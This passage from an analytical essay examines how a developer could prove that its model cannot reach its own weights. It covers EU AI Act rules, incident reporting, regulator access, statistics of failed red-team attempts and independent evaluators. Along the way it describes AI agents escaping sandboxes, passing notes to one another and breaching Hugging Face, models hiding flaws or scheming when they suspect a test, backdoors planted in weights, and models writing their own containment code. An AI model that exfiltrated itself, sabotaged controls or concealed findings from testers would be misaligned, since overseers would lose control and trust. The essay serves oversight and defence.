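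The same group calls for a review of any software interface with access to weights, and for hardening these interfaces with methods "such as output rate limiting". This is the closest the Code comes to a cap on outgoing data, and it gives no figure. Signatories also have to limit how many people have direct access that bypasses the hardened interfaces. This limit covers only people, so a developer could cut the number of engineers with such access from 200 to 20 and still let each of them run fifty AI agents with the same access.

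### Sandboxes against self-exfiltration

Appendix 4.4 covers insider threats and explicitly includes self-exfiltration and sabotage by models. Two of its four measures, background checks and training in recognising and reporting insider threats, apply to people. It also lists checks of the training data for signs of tampering, to protect against sabotage of model training. These checks would miss an agent that edits the training script instead.

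The Code lists "sandboxes around models, such as virtual machines and code execution isolation" as a measure against self-exfiltration. The stated objective is "reduction of the risk of model self-exfiltration". A developer whose sandbox made self-exfiltration less likely would meet this objective even if some agents could still escape. The Code sets stricter objectives for stored weights, including "prevention of unauthorised copying" and "prevention of unauthorised access".

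The Code requires a developer to reduce the risk that a model will reach its own weights, decide that the remaining risk is acceptable and explain why. That is a reasonable standard for a regulator to set, given how often sandboxes fail, but a developer can meet it without proving that its model cannot reach the weights.

Signatories also have to obtain assurance that the measures meet the Security Goal. They must run frequent red-team exercises, in which testers attack the company's systems, and pay outsiders who find flaws in its public-facing services. They must also test the integrity of staff periodically, install intrusion detection on all networks and devices, and keep a security team to respond to alerts.

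Outside review is the weakest part. Its objective is independent validation "if internal expertise is inadequate", and the company is usually the first to judge that. The largest developers have strong security teams, so they could argue that they don't need outside reviewers.

### What the regulator receives

Suppose M's developer has signed the Code and releases M in Europe on 1 July. By that date, it must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a Model Report with no redactions except those national security law requires. If the AI Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

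Several parts of this report resemble M's file. It has to contain:

- the Security Goal, all the security measures and an explanation of how they meet the goal, including how far they align with guidance such as RAND's report
- a justification for each measure that the developer replaced with an alternative
- the foreseeable conditions under which the case for acceptable risk would no longer hold
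- any available reports from outside security reviews, subject to confidentiality

The developer has to update the report when something materially undermines the report's reasoning, for example when the model gets new tools or comes close to causing a serious incident. It generally sends an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market. It also has to review its general safety framework every 12 months, or sooner if there is reason to doubt it, and record each time it did not follow the framework. An honest record would include the forgotten backup or the switched-off approval that M's auditor was looking for.

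The report differs from M's file in the evidence it must contain. For each relevant test of the model's abilities and behaviour, the Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that others can interpret the results. For security, the Code requires only descriptions, so a developer does not have to attach an export of its permissions, a log of failed connection attempts or the result of a test transfer. The AI Office can read that sandboxes have no route to the weights, but it can do little to check this from the report alone.

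The public receives even less information, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove details that would weaken security or reveal commercial secrets.

Timing is also a problem because the Model Report is not due until release. The claim about M covers 1 January to 30 June, when M existed only inside the company. The AI Office could therefore have no report on M during those six months, even though agents running on M were already working on the company's machines.

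### Five days to report an incident

Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning, or reasonably suspecting, that their model was involved. The Code includes "the (self-)exfiltration of model weights" among these breaches. The limit is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and ten days for a death.

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the model, the chain of events and the response so far. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving it, the developer sends a final report that analyzes the causes. The developer keeps the records for at least five years.

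The Code's definition of self-exfiltration includes access as well as transfer, so an agent that opened its own checkpoint without authorisation could trigger a report even if no data left the developer's systems. The wording favours reporting, because it lists self-exfiltration as an example of a serious breach and does not specify how much of the file the model has to take. A developer might still argue that only reading a file is not a "serious" breach.

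If an agent tried to reach the weights and failed, that would be a near miss, which the Code defines as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. The developer may have to update its Model Report after near misses, and patterns of them belong in a later incident report, but a single near miss does not by itself trigger a five-day deadline.

The deadline also depends on when the developer detects the incident. Anthropic's models breached other organisations in April 2026, and the company found out only in late July, so a five-day reporting period would not have started until then. A developer with no record of who read its checkpoints might never discover an incident to report. Samwald and colleagues point out that information about an incident is often scattered, and that a company may have lost or overwritten it by the time it notices the incident, so companies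 need to keep the relevant records before anything goes wrong.

### Models that are still in testing

The Code and the Commission seem to differ on whether the rules cover a model before its release. The Code applies throughout a model's life, including development before it reaches the market. But some lawyers argue that the Act itself covers only models already on the market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing. The official said the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

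This interpretation makes sense for attacks on other companies, and Punto Informatico expects that it could lead to the first court battles over the Act. It is a poor fit for models' access to weights. If an unreleased model in a Texas data centre read its own checkpoint or overwrote its successor's, no European company would suffer damage and nothing would reach the EU market. On the official's account, the Act might not apply, although under the Code, signatories should protect the weights at that stage and report such an event.

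A signatory could follow the Code anyway, and its reports would be useful. But M's developer could not assume that a European regulator was supervising the internal use of M between January and June.

### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the Commission can first require a company to hand over documents and other information that show compliance. Each request must include its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

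*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026), adopted on 20 July, describes what such an evaluation may involve. The Commission can request access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. It can also ask to inspect and change the system's state while the model is running. The access may include everything the developer's employees can reach, and the developer may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation.

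With this access, the Commission's experts could carry out most of the tests in M's file. They could start a sandbox and try to connect to the checkpoint store, or trace the links between accounts to find the coding agent's route through the training service. The regulation allows the Commission to make such an inspection but does not require it to.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, staff and resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation does not automatically disqualify experts who have such contracts. This is a sound safeguard, but it may leave few candidates, because the organisations that know these systems best often work for the developers. METR and Apollo Research, for example, both signed agreements with OpenAI in November.

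The Commission may require a developer to disable logs that would record the Commission's access, to the extent necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This is reasonable, since a developer that could watch the tests might adapt to them. But M's developer could no longer claim that its log contained every read of the weights, and an agent that obtained the evaluator's credential would be harder to detect. M's file would have to list the evaluation and its dates as an exception, and the evaluators would need to keep their own log.

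In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. An order keeping models off the market would not affect a model that its developer uses only internally.

Poor security can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The 3% limit applies to any company with turnover above €500 million, which includes all the largest developers.

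### What the Commission has asked so far

The Commission sent its first formal requests in late August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told the news site Euractiv that the security requests were mainly about how developers reduce the risk that humans or AI will steal a model. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, she also said the Commission was asking how much access developers give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor models after release. Some providers did not receive a request because they had already been in close contact with the Commission.

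This question is notable coming from a regulator because it covers the possibility that the model itself, as well as people, could steal the weights. However, Virkkunen described it in a single sentence, and neither the requests nor the answers are public. A company could answer with a general description of its sandboxes or with something close to M's file.

In October, Virkkunen confirmed that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, Rhein-Zeitung reported. On 6 November, the Commission sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, it asked how many incidents there had been, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices afterwards.

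Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not seem to know what their own agents were doing. The AI Office was still analysing the answers to the August requests.

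Some headlines called this an investigation, but Virkkunen was more careful, telling ECO that requests for information always come first and that investigations are also possible. None of the November questions, as reported, is about whether an agent read, copied or altered weights. A company that knew of such a case might disclose it in answering the question about types of incident.

### What developers have disclosed

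Developers have published a lot about their safeguards, but mostly in separate documents that each describe one control or one incident. The table lists some of these disclosures alongside the sub-claims in M's file and the matching measures in the Code.

| Sub-claim in M's file | What the Code asks of signatories | What a developer has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has listed every copy of the weights | A secure registry of all devices and locations | OpenAI gathered one model family's checkpoints in July 2026 and at first missed one that was still running |
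| No agent can read or alter a copy without authorisation | Access only for required software and people, with a check every six months | Anthropic requires a second person's approval before an employee gets access |
| No sandbox has a route to a copy | Sandboxes around models, frequent red-team exercises | OpenAI's models attacked its strengthened training environment and found gaps |
| A cap limits outgoing data on every route | Hardened interfaces, for example with output rate limits | Anthropic has caps, but has not published their size or the routes they cover |
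| Staff would notice a breach within 30 minutes | Intrusion detection and a security team, with no time limit | OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing |
| Every running instance matches an approved entry | No direct counterpart among the security measures | OpenAI's Control Room registers jobs on its research infrastructure |

Every row has an entry from at least one company, but no company has entries in all the rows. An entry shows only that a control exists or that somebody has tested part of it. For example, Anthropic's approval rule applies to employees and does not show what an agent can do through an employee's open session.

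The disclosures about failures are the most informative. Readers learn more about how hard it is to keep an inventory from OpenAI's account of the missed checkpoint than they would from a promise to keep one. OpenAI's report that its own models found gaps also describes a test, who performed it and the result. Evidence in M's file should take the same form.

Google DeepMind's technical safety paper has some of the best advice on the subject, but its recommendations are not evidence that Google has put the controls in place.

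METR's template for safety frameworks is stricter than the Code because it calls for preventing self-exfiltration, not just reducing the risk. A company that adopted METR's wording would be promising roughly what M's developer claims, at least about copying weights out, and a reader could reasonably ask the company for evidence.

Unlike these documents, Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026 is written for investors, who can sue over risks that a company has hidden. Anthropic therefore has reason to admit weaknesses, but also to list dangers that may never arise, so the warnings in such a filing are poor evidence that something has gone wrong. The statement that Anthropic's monitoring is incomplete is more useful because it describes the company's current arrangements. If M's developer had made the same statement, it could not claim that staff would notice every breach within 30 minutes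 unless it had separate records of access to the weights.

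## Where is the claim hard to verify?

Suppose M's developer completes its file and lets an outsider read all of it. The file reports 300 attempts to get from a sandbox to the checkpoint store, all of which failed. These failures are weaker evidence that the access controls work than most people would expect.

### What 300 failures prove

Assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same unknown probability *p* of success. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, an unbroken run of failures would be a remarkable coincidence, so the record rules out large values. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would produce such a record less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies

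(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a medical paper, derives the same formula for small trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 300 failed attempts, the bound is 1%. With the 400 failed connection attempts in the earlier example, it is 0.75%.

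A 1% success rate is still high for an agent that can try often, because another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. To be 95% confident that the next *N* attempts have less than a 5% chance of producing any success, a tester would first need about 58*N* straight failures. If *N* were 141,006, the number of cyber evaluations that Anthropic ran, the tester would need more than 8 million failures.

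The bound also assumes that testers notice every success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for side effects before trusting a report that found none. If testers notice only a share *d* of successes, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*), so for testers who miss half of them, the bound after 300 attempts is 2% rather than 1%.

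### Attackers that adapt and models that improve

The 300 attempts may not be independent. If a tester runs the same connection script 300 times on an unchanged network, it will probably fail every time for the same reason, so the last 299 runs add almost no evidence.

An attacker can also learn from failure. Suppose a sandbox has 1,000 possible routes out and one is open. Testers who pick a route at random 300 times have a 74% chance of missing it. If they miss it, they would report that at most 1% of attempts succeed, which is correct for random attempts, since the true rate is 0.1%. But an agent that never tries the same route twice will get out within 1,000 attempts. Its chance per attempt rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500 after 500 failures. Agents that leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's did, can divide the routes among themselves.

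Researchers have measured how much more often attacks succeed when they are adapted to a defence, using jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the average success rate against defences on a small Qwen model was 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. On a Llama model the gap was 11.5 percentage points. These defences try to stop a model from following bad instructions, so the figures can't be used to estimate how often an agent would get past a closed network route. But they are good evidence that a fixed set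 of attacks can make a weak defence look strong.

The results also may not hold for a stronger model, because *p* applies only to the model and sandbox that were tested. If exploiting a flaw takes a skill that the tested model lacks, *p* is zero for that model, and even a million failed attempts would not reveal a flaw that the next model might find on its first attempt.

Testers should therefore have the sandbox's design documents, notes from earlier attempts and at least as much computing time as a real agent could get. They should repeat the work for each new model and report which ideas they tried as well as how many attempts. The 3/*n* bound remains useful when future conditions resemble the test, as in estimating how often staff miss a randomly timed drill. For the sandbox, removing a network connection is better evidence than any number of failed attempts to use it. Even then, nobody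 can calculate the chance that a new model will find a route that no tester considered.

### Copies that nobody listed

An inventory can be right about every copy of the weights it lists and still omit others. A second search can help estimate how many are missing. Suppose the inventory lists 200 copies, and a separate team finds 150, of which 144 (96%) are on the list. If the list also contains 96% of all copies, there are about 208. The developer now knows of 206, the 200 listed and the six the team added, so about two are still missing.

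This estimate is too low if both searches tend to miss the same copies, as they might with an offline backup or a compressed file in an unusual format. The method is therefore least reliable for unusual copies, which are the most important ones to find.

Encryption reduces this problem. If every stored copy is encrypted and the key service gives keys only to approved servers, a forgotten copy is useless on its own. Staff can then track a few keys instead of hundreds of files. Encryption doesn't protect copies made before it began or taken from a server's memory after decryption. RAND (2024) reported that neither gathering weights on a few monitored systems nor confidential computing was widely used at the time, so stray unencrypted copies may be most common for older models.

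A listed copy may also have changed since it was listed. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes an experiment in which the security company ProjectDiscovery hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model. In a coding agent, the altered model handed over a project's credentials when a trigger appeared. In another study, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Good answers from M therefore don't prove that nobody altered it. M's developer has to compare each file's fingerprint with one recorded when training ended. If someone tampered with the weights during training, there may be no clean version to compare against.

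### Evidence that expires within hours

A developer's staff and software might make 2,000 changes a day to permissions, networks and programs. If each change had a 1 in 100,000 chance of accidentally opening a route to the weights, the 181 days covered by the claim about M would include 362,000 changes, with a 97% chance of at least one such accident. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that systems inside a company may change faster than its products, because no customers depend on a stable version and no release date forces a review.

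Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous checks for configuration drift, the gradual departure of settings from what someone approved. M's developer could go further by writing its access rule as a program that recalculates everyone's effective access whenever someone proposes a change, and rejects the change if it breaks the rule. Unlike a nightly export of permissions, this would stop a dangerous setting before it took effect. An auditor can test the program by proposing a forbidden change.

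The program can follow only the links someone has described to it. For example, OpenAI's package service let agents pass notes to one another, but few engineers would have entered it as a link between agents. A configuration check may also miss a software flaw, because software can do something its settings forbid even when those settings are all correct.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an access path that stayed open for several weeks. A few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used models outside their assigned work. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Nobody took any weights. The fast response is to Anthropic's credit, but a statement that only authorised people could use these models would have been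 false for weeks without the company knowing.

When a configuration record fails, staff need a record of what agents did, and Anthropic's monitoring has gaps. In August, the security blog ai.rud.is (2026) noted that the company's later review of activity did not cover all employees or all use of sensitive clusters. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company also disclosed, in its August report, a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources were unmonitored and unrestricted. In such a case, a developer could perhaps reconstruct what the agents were able to do but might never learn whether they did it.

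### Models that suspect a test

If M is better at finding flaws than its human testers, M's developer can have it attack its own sandbox, as OpenAI proposed for models in training. But M may hold back or conceal what it finds if it suspects a test.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reviews evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. In one case, OpenAI and Apollo Research had trained a model to scheme, or secretly work against its developer, less often. The model schemed rarely in ordinary tests but substantially more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about being tested.

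*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. Where the models' reasoning was visible, they seemed to suspect a test in 19% of the hazardous tasks that required a single response, and in 6% of those where they saw the result of each action before choosing the next. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, and *SayDo* found no systematic influence on outcomes. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test where refusing might be correct, but then poured the hazardous liquid because the instruction was explicit. The percentages exclude any suspicion that a model did not put into words.

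A model that suspects it is being tested could skew the result of a weight-access test in either direction. It may not try to break out of the sandbox if it thinks the test measures obedience, but it may try harder than usual if it thinks the test measures hacking skill. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think about tests in several ways that affect behaviour differently, so suppressing all such thoughts together is not a reliable remedy.

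Planting flaws is a more practical check. Before the test, engineers could hide 20 known flaws of varying difficulty in a copy of the sandbox. If M finds 18 of them, it is probably both skilled and trying. If it finds three, its report that there are no other flaws is almost no evidence that the sandbox is secure. Outside experts and other developers' models can also search the same sandbox. METR (2026) describes an exercise in which METR attacked Anthropic's monitoring of agents, with substantial access to internal systems. METR found several new vulnerabilities, but none severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

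M could still report all 20 planted flaws and conceal a real one. A developer can rely on M's reports of flaws, because engineers can reproduce the flaws, but should give much less weight to M's failure to report more.

### When models write the controls

Transformer reported in July 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had written more than 80% of the company's internal code. It also reported that OpenAI had raised the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. Neither figure shows how much of the code that protects weights comes from models, but it would be surprising if none of it did. If some does, a model is helping to maintain the controls that are supposed to contain it.

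Sabotage could be hard to distinguish from an honest mistake. An agent might put two checks in the wrong order or leave one account out of a rule, as a tired engineer might. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 treats backdoors in code, self-exfiltration and a persistent rogue deployment as separate pathways to harm, but a single backdoor in the checkpoint store could lead to both self-exfiltration and a rogue deployment.

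Reviewing a sample of changes is unlikely to catch a single malicious one. If agents make 5,000 changes in a month and an auditor reads 100, the chance that the bad change is among them is 2%, and the auditor would still have to recognise it. Another instance of the same model can read all 5,000 cheaply, but it may have the same blind spots as the instance that wrote the change or, in the worst case, the same aims.

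It is better to keep the code that enforces access small and separate. Suppose that it has 50,000 lines and a careful engineer reads 200 lines an hour. One person could then read all of it in 250 hours, which is affordable for something this important. An independent reviewer could do several things with this code:

- read every line, and check in the history who wrote and approved each change
- build the program from the source on a separate machine and compare its fingerprint with that of the version in use
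- submit changes with planted flaws to see whether the developer's staff catch them

The code still depends on an operating system, libraries and a compiler (which turns source code into something a machine can run), and no reviewer will read all of these in full. The developer also has to keep agents' changes out of the code until the next review, or have people approve each change.

### Showing secrets to outsiders

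Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. This is a fair point about weights. A good security design should hold up even if attackers know it, but a current list of exceptions and unfixed flaws would show them where to start.

Secure review on the company's premises is the main alternative to publication. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing the withheld information. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture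 remain off limits. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, and that Anthropic may share details of the architecture when there is a strong enough reason. A reviewer checking a claim about access to weights would need one such detail, the size of the weight file, to calculate how long a transfer would take under a cap on outbound data.

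Reviewers are also a security risk, because an agent could steal their logins or deceive them. OpenAI's outside reviewers may receive model checkpoints and source code, as thezvi reports. The companies also worry that reviewers could take secrets to competitors. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two measures under discussion. Employees would watch the reviewers at work, and reviewers could not work at two companies at the same time. Having employees watch could make staff less willing to speak openly.

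Checking who can reach the weights requires less access than studying how a model behaves. A reviewer needs permissions, logs, fingerprints and a sandbox to test, but not the weights themselves. The developer can add the reviewer's account to the authorised list with an end date.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software a server is running without seeing any secrets. An auditor could read the inference software and publish its fingerprint, which anyone could then compare with the servers' signed reports. But the reports cover only the servers that produce them, so they can't reveal a machine running an unlisted copy. They are also only as trustworthy as the hardware. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. For access logs, an ordinary program that counts reads by each identity would be easier to trust, especially if the AI doing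 the summarising would be the model whose access is in question.

Most people will depend on a summary by a reviewer they trust. METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review that discussed the redactions in the public version (METR, 2026). Readers could learn from the review whether someone independent had seen the missing parts and what METR thought of them.

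Security professionals disagree about how useful such reviews are. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the METR arrangement the best news he had seen all week. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs responds that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and will spend most of their time keeping up with documents. Krell is probably right that six people can't audit a whole company, but with full access and no other work, they could check one narrow claim about weights reasonably well.

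Embedded evaluators may also not be independent of the developer. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) supports embedded review but warns that it may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

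METR is unusually open about its compromises. Companies taking part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw without public notice, so readers would not have known if a fifth company had joined and then left. Companies could also remove non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned removals only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it acknowledged that its need for good working relationships with the companies influenced such decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them, but people who want assurance that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill have reason to be dissatisfied.

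### Evidence at cloud providers

A developer that rents its servers depends on the cloud provider for some of the evidence, such as who entered the building and which of the provider's administrators used maintenance tools on the machines. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, the post that warned of espionage by cloud companies, concedes that being caught taking weights would badly damage a company's business and reputation. That risk deters a provider's executives, but not an agent that has obtained an administrator's login.

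M's developer could ask each provider for a statement that covers the same servers and the same six months as its own file. A provider's standard security report may not be enough, since it usually describes controls for all customers rather than the machines that held M. Confidential computing reduces how much the developer has to trust the provider's staff, though the hardware limits its protection. Outside testers also hold evidence. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. M's file would need evidence that the testers followed such practices, not only that they committed to them.

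### Models that the public never sees

Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI contacted it, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). But if an agent reads a checkpoint inside its developer's own data centre, there is no outside victim to notice.

A model used only internally also lacks the evidence that public use provides. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) wrote that it was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without major incidents. M had no such record between January and June. An outside test just before release would come too late to help. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the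 Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

Regulators have a similar problem. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators can't independently find out which models a company uses internally, and can't request documents about a model they don't know exists. California's law on frontier models requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the underlying test data, and has no mechanism for independent verification. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

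*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers write a system card before they use a highly advanced model internally, and share it with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. Under this proposal, the agencies would have known about M when its internal use began, but they would still depend on the developer to tell them about every model. If a developer left one out, an employee would be most likely to reveal it. Kwon and Casper compared the laws in January 2026 and found that California's protected some employees who make such reports, while New York's did not.
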